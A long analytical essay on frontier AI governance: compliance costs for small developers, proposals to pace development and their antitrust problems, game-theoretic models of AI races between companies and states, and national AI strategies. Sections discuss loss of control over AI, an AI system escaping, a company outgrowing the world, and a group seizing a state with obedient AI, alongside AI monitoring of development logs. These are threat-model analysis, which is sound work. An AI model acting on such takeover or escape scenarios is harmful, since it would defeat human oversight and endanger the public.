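Proving that a model is safe costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The figure may not be right, but it can serve as an example. A cost of $200 million a year is 0.4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 40% for one with $500 million. The smaller company could buy a smaller audit, but it could not cut the cost of a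 secure data centre or a round-the-clock monitoring team in proportion to its revenue.

In an August 2026 post that The Code archived, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading developers and favour smaller ones. His example was California's SB 53, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic also states in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

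Exemptions like this protect small companies while they stay small. They do less for a company that is about to challenge the leaders, since it would take on the whole burden as soon as it crossed the threshold. In the example, a company whose revenue grew by $20 million, from $490 million to $510 million, would face a $200 million bill. Phasing in the duties would help, as would having a public body pay for part of the testing.

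Waiting is also expensive, and a six-month queue may ruin a company with only one model to sell, though it is just an annoyance for one that can live off its previous models. The investor David Sacks has called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and warned that models would get stuck in long queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but a thriving industry can still have very few companies. Commercial flying is remarkably safe, and two manufacturers build most of the large jets.

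### When the leaders coordinate

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leaders slow down together, in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

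Much of the suspicion comes from that phrase. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it.

Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly also look a lot like a cartel. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of it. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, answered that he was very suspicious of companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere,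 who objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, using the companies' own public statements as evidence. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The agreement to hold back that makes a pause work can also be what raises those concerns.

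Whether pacing concentrates the gains depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a leader and a follower both double their capability every four months, and the follower is four months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. If only the leader slows, to one doubling every eight months, the follower catches up after eight months. Slowing only the leaders therefore spreads capability. The ranking stays the same if the follower has to slow down too, or if the leaders block its progress.

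Amodei's plan includes some blocking. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes a tension in his essay between wanting American companies to slow down and wanting the United States to pull further ahead of China. He would extend the American lead through chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but these barriers would matter more than the speed limit for countries outside the agreement.

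The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much more modest. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with no new legal requirements. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common government-appointed auditor or testing method, though they will meet regularly to set standards.

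For now, the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI or keep anyone out of the market, but these meetings could matter later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, smaller American developers and foreign companies selling in the United States might have to meet standards that six large companies had written.

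### Why fewer rivals might be safer

Concentration has so far looked like an unwelcome side effect of safety, but it may also be a cause. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more companies share them, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of disaster when AGI arrives rises.

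In a simplified example, an industry has 100 researchers, 60 of them working on speed, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of those 60. One company then moves five of its speed researchers to safety.

| Number of companies | Its speed researchers | Its chance of winning | Share of its chance that it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 60 to 55 | stays at 100% | none |
| 2 | from 30 to 25 | from 50% to 45% | 9% |
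| 4 | from 15 to 10 | from 25% to 18% | 27% |

The same five researchers do the same safety work in each row, but the company gives up far more for that work when it has more rivals.

In the model, more money always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. Above a critical size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can improve welfare in some circumstances, but so can limits on resources, ways of making binding commitments, and the entry of a cautious public developer. These alternatives leave more companies in business than a merger does.

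Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. The danger is loss of control over AI, so the model covers how the world might reach safe AI and leaves out how customers fare.

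| Policy in Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety | 53.6% |
| A common rule limits the speed of all three | 4.1% |

The first figure is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on it, but the comparison is still informative. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race because audits and safety budgets leave each company with as much to gain from speeding up as before. The common rule lengthens the final stage of development from 18 months to 69 without removing any of the companies.

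Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the companies just as much. If every company published its findings on capability at once, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Unlike a monopoly, this would spread the technology as widely as possible. But real companies would be reluctant to give up the profits from a lead, and they release open models late and keep some research private. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, who might not slow down.

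Having few companies does not guarantee caution either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising companies can sometimes pause without a government order. When they are level with each other, they pause if their models are only slightly more capable than current safety methods can handle, but race if the models are far beyond that limit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that competition can produce too little entry, because companies wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

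The case for fewer rivals is strongest when nobody can enforce a common limit on how fast they develop AI. If somebody can, most of the safety benefit is available without a monopoly.

### How a few safe companies could still leave gains for others

Two or three companies that all sell safe AI would still compete on price, because an agreement on development speed does not fix prices. But executives who meet regularly to discuss safety might also find it easier to avoid undercutting each other. An antitrust waiver that covered only safety discussions, with a government official in the room, would reduce that risk.

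Open-weight models also hold prices down, but this protection weakens as models become more dangerous. A regulator may require developers to be able to withdraw a harmful model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Open models might then remain available for drafting contracts, but not for biology or cyber defence, where the leaders could charge most.

Outside evaluators could remove some of the need for a lead. Under Anthropic's policy, strong evidence that every rival is safe also obliges the company to be careful, and evaluators working inside all the companies could supply that evidence. Companies could then be careful even if none of them had a lead. Every company would have to trust the evaluators, however, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may not convince its rivals.

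For restricted capabilities, a public regulator could publish the conditions for access and require the developer to serve anyone who meets them at the same price. A hospital in Nairobi that passed the security checks would then have the same claim to access as one in Chicago. This would be much better than a private list, but a regulator in the leading state answers to that state's government, which could rewrite the conditions in a dispute.

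### Could one company outgrow the world?

If these protections failed, the gains might go to a single company rather than to the leading state as a whole. In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson concludes that it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, then use the lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. Davidson also mentions sabotaging rivals and lobbying for favourable regulation. A safety rule that only one company could meet would be very effective at creating such a monopoly, whether or not regulators intended it.

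A monopoly on thinking would not be enough, because an economy also needs factories, machines and power stations. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not simply buy a majority of it. It would have to build capital that reproduces itself. If the company started with $1 trillion of such capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

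But Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, or 0.4% of what everyone else has. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, and other companies would presumably have comparable AI long before then. If everyone else's capital also doubled every year, the company would never catch up. Davidson later added that the company might start from a more advanced position because AI had already rapidly improved its own software. That makes faster doubling more plausible, but monthly doubling is still an extreme assumption for physical capital.

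A company has one advantage over a country, in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help others copy its technology, whereas a government has to restrain many companies that all want to sell.

The company's own government would have strong reasons to stop it, since so much industrial power could easily become military power. Davidson imagines the company resisting by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and making the government depend on its services. Washington's interventions in 2026 over access to models suggest it would act well before a company owned half the world's factories. But the president called his accord with the six companies "self-policing", so the government may be slower to interfere with their growth.

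Government intervention would not necessarily spread the gains. A government might break the company up, tax it heavily or force it to license its technology, but it might instead take control of the AI and keep the monopoly. The beneficiary would then be whoever controlled the government.

### Seizing a state with obedient AI

Davidson imagines a small group seizing a country and running it with obedient AI. The group might come from a company, the armed forces or the government.

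Conspirators today depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders, and any of them can warn somebody. Suppose each person involved in a plot has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people has only about a 14% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, the chance rises to 96%. After a coup, a ruler still needs people to collect taxes and keep the electricity on, but a ruler with enough obedient AI and robots would need far fewer of them.

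Solving alignment does not prevent this, so operators must also be limited. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt internal controls strong enough to stop employees from misusing the most capable models, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one area where competition over safety could directly reduce the risk of a single beneficiary, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. The company itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

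Such controls should work reasonably well against a few rogue engineers. They would be weaker against a company's entire leadership, or against a government that could order the company to switch them off. Outside evaluators would make either kind of plot harder to hide. Other developers would be a further obstacle, since a group that controlled one company's AI would still face whatever systems its rivals and their customers had. Merging the companies to make them less hasty would remove that obstacle.

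## How the size of the winner's prize drives a race

The prospect of a single beneficiary can change what states do long before anyone has won. A state that would lose little by coming second can take the time to develop AI carefully, but the more it would lose, the more reason it has to cut corners. Its rival usually has the same reason.

The winner's prize, W, measures how much better it is for a state to win the race safely than for a rival to do so. At W = 0, a state does not care who wins, while at W = 1, a rival's safe victory would be as bad for it as a disaster. A government that expects the first superintelligence to let its owner dominate the world would put W near 1.

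### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper calls the prize "enmity", *e*, because *e* measures how much a team minds another team's success.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

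Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

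Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
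| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows everyone's capability can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to take risks if a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, in which case extra teams make the race safer. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win against four others than against one.

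The percentages depend heavily on μ, and nobody knows its value for AI. The direction of enmity's effect is the more useful result because it does not depend heavily on μ.

### A race between two states

This example is the author's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. Two equally capable states each choose whether to pause or race. Pausing means developing AI slowly enough to make it completely safe, so a state that pauses can still win. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. A racer's win is safe 85% of the time and otherwise ends in disaster for both states.

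A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. A state that races against a pauser wins safely 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of the time, and its rival wins safely 20% of the time. The racing state's expected payoff is therefore 0.68 + 0.2(1 − W), or 0.88 − 0.2W.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | W = 0.1 | W = 0.25 | W = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
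| Pause | Pause | 1 − 0.5W | 0.950 | 0.875 | 0.600 |
| Race | Pause | 0.88 − 0.2W | 0.860 | 0.830 | 0.720 |
| Pause | Race | 0.88 − 0.68W | 0.812 | 0.710 | 0.336 |
| Race | Race | 0.85 − 0.425W | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.510 |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when W is below 0.4, because 1 − 0.5W is then more than 0.88 − 0.2W. If the rival races, pausing is better only when W is below about 0.12, because 0.88 − 0.68W is then more than 0.85 − 0.425W.

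A state should therefore pause if W is below 0.12, regardless of what its rival does. If W is between 0.12 and 0.4, it should do what it expects its rival to do. If W is above 0.4, it should race regardless. Yet both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race at every value of W, because the payoff in the first row of the table is always higher than in the last.

In the middle range, the states are in a trust dilemma. Each prefers that both pause and will pause if it expects the other to, but will race if it expects the other to race. Above 0.4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will pause, and both end up worse off than if they had paused together.

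In a trust dilemma, inspectors who can show that each side is pausing may be enough, because neither side wants to cheat a rival that is keeping its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors would only confirm to each state that its rival is easy to beat, so the states would need penalties for cheating or transfers that lower W.

A state also needs more trust in its rival to pause when the prize, W, is larger. At W = 0.15, it should pause if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that its rival will. This threshold rises to 43% at W = 0.25 and 80% at W = 0.35.

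These thresholds depend on how much speed a state gains by cutting corners. If a racer beat a pauser only 60% of the time, the trust dilemma would run from a W of about 0.71 to 0.9, and racing would always be the best choice only above 0.9. If AI were certain to be safe however fast states built it, racing would be best at any W above zero, but it would no longer cause disasters.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

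The example treats disaster as no worse than total defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its model has the same structure and the same 15% risk, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers, but a disaster can have a payoff of −C, where C may be larger than the value of winning.

In the worked example, this change multiplies both thresholds by 1 + C. Even at W = 1, the states are in a trust dilemma once C exceeds 1.5, and once C exceeds 7.5, each should pause whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest, contrary to the common objection that every state would want to break it.

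Their formulas also show how much C has to rise when two states are equally capable. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about the technology.

| W and σ | Racer's chance of beating a pauser | C above which restraint is stable if the rival pauses | C above which a state pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

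Doubling the uncertainty, σ, has the same effect as cutting the prize by 30%, or by considerably more if the rival is racing. σ is easier to understand as a measure of how little a state gains by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their model.

When the states are unequal, another outcome is possible, which the paper calls Subversion. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because a gamble is its best chance. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice, racing multiplies a state's odds by four as before, and C is 0. Joint restraint is then stable only up to W = 0.25, compared with 0.4 for equal states. Between 0.25 and about 0.29, only the follower races, and above that both do.

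The conclusion that a moratorium is becoming more likely has weaker support than the mathematics. Roussel and colleagues infer that people's estimates of C are rising from open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but this is little evidence of what the American or Chinese government would give up to avoid losing.

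### When the rival will go ahead anyway

The prospect of a more harmful disaster makes restraint more attractive only if restraint reduces the chance of that disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race in which restraint doesn't reduce that chance, because the rival is about to deploy its own equally dangerous AI.

Say that AI is worth V to the winner, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. A disaster costs each side D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

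- to the leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- to the follower: −(1 − π)D

The difference is πV − I, which does not depend on D. Each side would rather lead than follow whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster.

With π = 0.85, I = 1 and D = 100, leading beats following once the prize V exceeds about 1.2, but deploying is better than nobody deploying only if V exceeds 18.8. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because rational players deploy there even though they expect to lose. A larger D widens the region. If the follower received half of the prize, being first would have no advantage and the region would vanish.

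The race gets worse when a state believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose D is 10, and a state thinks its own AI would be 90% safe and its rival's only 80%. It would then deploy an AI with no economic value, just to prevent the rival from deploying first. Both states may reason this way, although at most one can be right.

The worked example gives Tan's result if a racer always beats a pauser, rather than 80% of the time. When the rival races, the chance of disaster is then 15% whether the other state races or pauses, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice and racing is better for any W above zero. But if the rival pauses, pausing too still removes the risk entirely, so a large enough C still makes pausing worthwhile.

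Tan accepts a version of this point. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states decide before the race begins, and they can choose restraint if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will keep accelerating. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that fear of disaster restrains states most effectively early on, while each side still believes the other might stop.

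Tan's model also compares the payoffs at a single moment. It includes a formula in which more research time makes AI safer, but leaves out the value of waiting for that research. If both sides could see that another year would make deployment much safer, they would have more to negotiate about than the model allows.

### When rivals can see each other and respond

The models so far let each side choose only once, or cover only the final decision to deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. Danger arises when the more advanced AI exceeds what safety methods can handle. These methods improve steadily at a fraction *g* of the top speed of AI development.

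A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three cases for companies that start level:

| Risk of disaster | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
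| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies can pace themselves at much lower levels of danger. Patience also helps when the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, because patient companies give more weight to the greater risks later in the race.

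The middle case closely resembles a trust dilemma. In one calculation with λ = 0.9, a company that is slightly ahead slows down while its rival races on. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep both companies racing, even though both would earn more if they slowed down together.

Restraint does not always get harder when a rival's success hurts more. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 in the first set of numbers, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the companies now gain less from racing together. The upper boundary stays the same. This differs from the two-state example, where a larger W always favours racing, because here a company that breaks away can expect its rival to catch up and punish it by racing forever.

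That threat works only if the rival notices the cheating. If companies wait a long time before releasing their best models, a cheat can build up a lead before being noticed. So at moderate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short. With the same numbers and a constant risk, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes races more dangerous, while in this model it makes them safer. The teams in the Armstrong model choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by taking more risks. Companies that can see and respond to each other's choices can also deter each other. Governments can do the same, which is a good reason to prefer the newer result for them, but they may misread what they see. Rendall and colleagues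 point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might conclude that it is likely to win.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Companies might hurry even without a prize for coming first, because they are impatient for the benefits of AI or ignore the danger to others. Gan tries to separate these motives in the model of three racing companies.

Gan measures danger as a hazard that accumulates over time. At racing speed it totals about 139 points, which equals a 75% chance of catastrophe, and another month of delay would remove about 8.3 points. A company that ignored the prize, discounted the future by 0.25% a month and counted only a third of the danger would refuse a month's delay only if it removed less than 0.75 points. The contest to be first must therefore account for the remaining nine tenths or so of the 8.3 points.

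This result is striking, but it depends on an inferred value for the strength of the contest. Gan assumes that racing companies devote half of their computing power to research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces this behaviour, without any measurement of how much the companies want to win.

The share also depends on which motive Gan removes first:

| Catastrophe probability at racing speed | Share of the excess risk removed by ending the contest first | Average over both orders |
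|---|---|---|
| 75% | over 90% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 44% |

At 25%, these figures imply that ending the contest second removes only about 19% of the excess risk, because the contest has less effect once a company counts all the danger. A company that counts only a third of the danger values everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize, three times as much relative to that danger.

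The calculation fails if the final stage of development takes less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed behaviour. Gan therefore gives good reason to think the prize matters a great deal, but does not provide a reliable estimate of how much.

### What people did in a laboratory race

Direct evidence on behaviour is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

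Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30% risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which discusses the same game, explains that the player furthest ahead won a prize of 100 but lost everything if the setback occurred. The loser never faced a setback and kept the earnings from each round.

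Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it did not.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 players was that people copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same rose by more than 80%, and this held in several versions of the analysis.

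The finding on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose slightly with a larger lead. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this comparison before the experiment, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

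The copying fits a trust dilemma, in which people race because they expect others to. But the prize was the same in every group, so the experiment does not test whether a larger prize (W) produces more racing. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone. And the players lacked the advisers, spies and months to think that governments have.

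### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing also undermine it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. From them, the paper derives three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win.

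One risk of a race to superintelligence is war, because a rival might attack the leader's project before it is finished, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The leader could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. The leader could try to hide the project, but superintelligence would probably need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

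Even without a war, the winner might lose control of its AI. To overpower every other army and every rival AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. A system that strong would also do the most damage if it escaped. Solving alignment would prevent the loss of control, but war would still be possible, and the few people in charge of the AI could still use it against their own country's institutions.

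Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and could stop racing if they could check on each other. In their illustrative table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual order, the table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. The table describes a trust dilemma only if the racer gets the 2. In that case, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even poor inspections would be enough.

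The worked example is less hopeful. For a state that cares only about its survival, Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as equal to extinction, so W = 1 and C = 0. With a 15% risk of disaster, racing yields 0.68 and pausing yields 0.5 if the rival pauses. If the rival races, racing yields 0.425 and pausing yields 0.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone could not end it.

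At W = 1, the example becomes a trust dilemma if between 37.5% and 60% of racers' wins turn out badly, and above 60% pausing is always best. If war, loss of control and a domestic seizure of power each had an independent 15% chance of ruining a racer's win, together they would ruin about 39% of wins, just enough for a trust dilemma. Without the seizure of power, the figure would be about 28%, and racing would again be best whatever the rival does. Leaders who expect to control the AI themselves may not count such a seizure as a loss, so the case for pausing depends heavily on the risk least likely to deter them.

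Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is easier to defend for the agreement they have in mind, under which nobody builds superintelligence and both states stay independent. The pause in the worked example only slows the race, so each state still expects to lose half the time. A state that broke their agreement alone would have no competitor and would win safely 85% of the time. It would therefore prefer to keep the agreement if it valued continued independence at more than 0.85, where a safe win is worth 1.

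A state that only wants to survive would value independence at nearly 1, because victory would add little to its security, while a state that wants primacy might value independence at 0.6 and break the agreement. A government's stated goals are some evidence of which game it is in, so if it declares that it must win, its rival has less reason to trust a pause.

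## What governments say they want from AI, and what they do

Governments declare four kinds of aims for AI. Primacy means staying ahead of every rival. Denial means keeping something, such as advanced chips, from a rival. Parity or self-reliance means keeping up with the leader, or at least no longer depending on it. Shared benefit means that other countries gain too.

To see how the aims differ, suppose that AI becomes twice as good in both the leading country and its rival.

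| Declared aim | Effect of equal improvement | Could both countries succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | The lead is no larger | No |
| Denial | The rival has more of what the government wanted to keep from it | Only if neither has the capability |
| Parity or self-reliance | Neither falls behind the other | Yes |
| Shared benefit | Both are better off | Yes |

If two governments both want primacy, at least one will fail, however well AI turns out. The loser could still prosper, as West Germany and South Korea did while the United States was far ahead of them. But when a government says it wants primacy, its rivals have to guess how it would treat them if it succeeded.

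### The wording of official plans

In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July. It describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". In race-model terms, this is close to an official statement that the winner's prize is large. "Dominance" need not mean the complete world domination Bostrom describes, but foreign readers cannot be sure how far short of that it falls.

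The plan also contains two of the other aims. It presents denying computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security. It also offers a form of shared benefit with a political condition, by making American chips, models and software available to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

Joe Biden's administration had similar aims. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Earlier administrations had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead.

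China's State Council published its main AI plan in 2017. Its goals are to build a "first-mover advantage" and to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, which amounts to seeking primacy. Self-reliance has since become a more prominent goal. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master high-end chips and basic software for itself.

Chinese officials speak differently to foreigners. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, treats AI as a potential "international public good" and promises help for poorer countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

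Comparing this document with *Winning the Race* would unfairly suggest that one country wants to share and the other to dominate. The better match for the American plan is the 2017 plan that the State Council wrote for Chinese ministries and provinces. In these two domestic plans, both governments want to be first.

The European Union talks about leading in AI while planning to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that global leadership was "still up for grabs". The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, proposes "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so that Europeans can train large models at home. The plan is mainly for self-reliance, since American companies already had larger sites.

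India's stated aims are self-reliance and shared benefit. The slogan of its national AI programme is "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", and the motto of the summit it hosted in February 2026 was welfare and happiness for all. Both aims make sense for a country that is unlikely to lead in AI.

The United Nations has no AI industry to promote, and its texts on AI are almost entirely about shared benefit. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-drafted resolution on safe AI for development and a Chinese-drafted one on helping countries build the skills to use AI. Neither resolution requires governments to provide chips, models or money.

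### Selling chips to a rival

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the American government stopped companies from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. This put the stated policy of denial into practice, but policy has gone back and forth since then. In December 2025, Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reported that AMD had licences to ship its MI308 chip to China and was ready to pay the American government 15% to do so. Nvidia was still lobbying for permission to sell its stronger H200.

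Nvidia had largely got the looser export controls it wanted by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to one contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States had eased its controls on chips such as the H200 but kept strict ones on its best chips and on chipmaking machines. The Next Web (2026) described sales in controlled volumes "with a 25% pass-through", the American government's cut.

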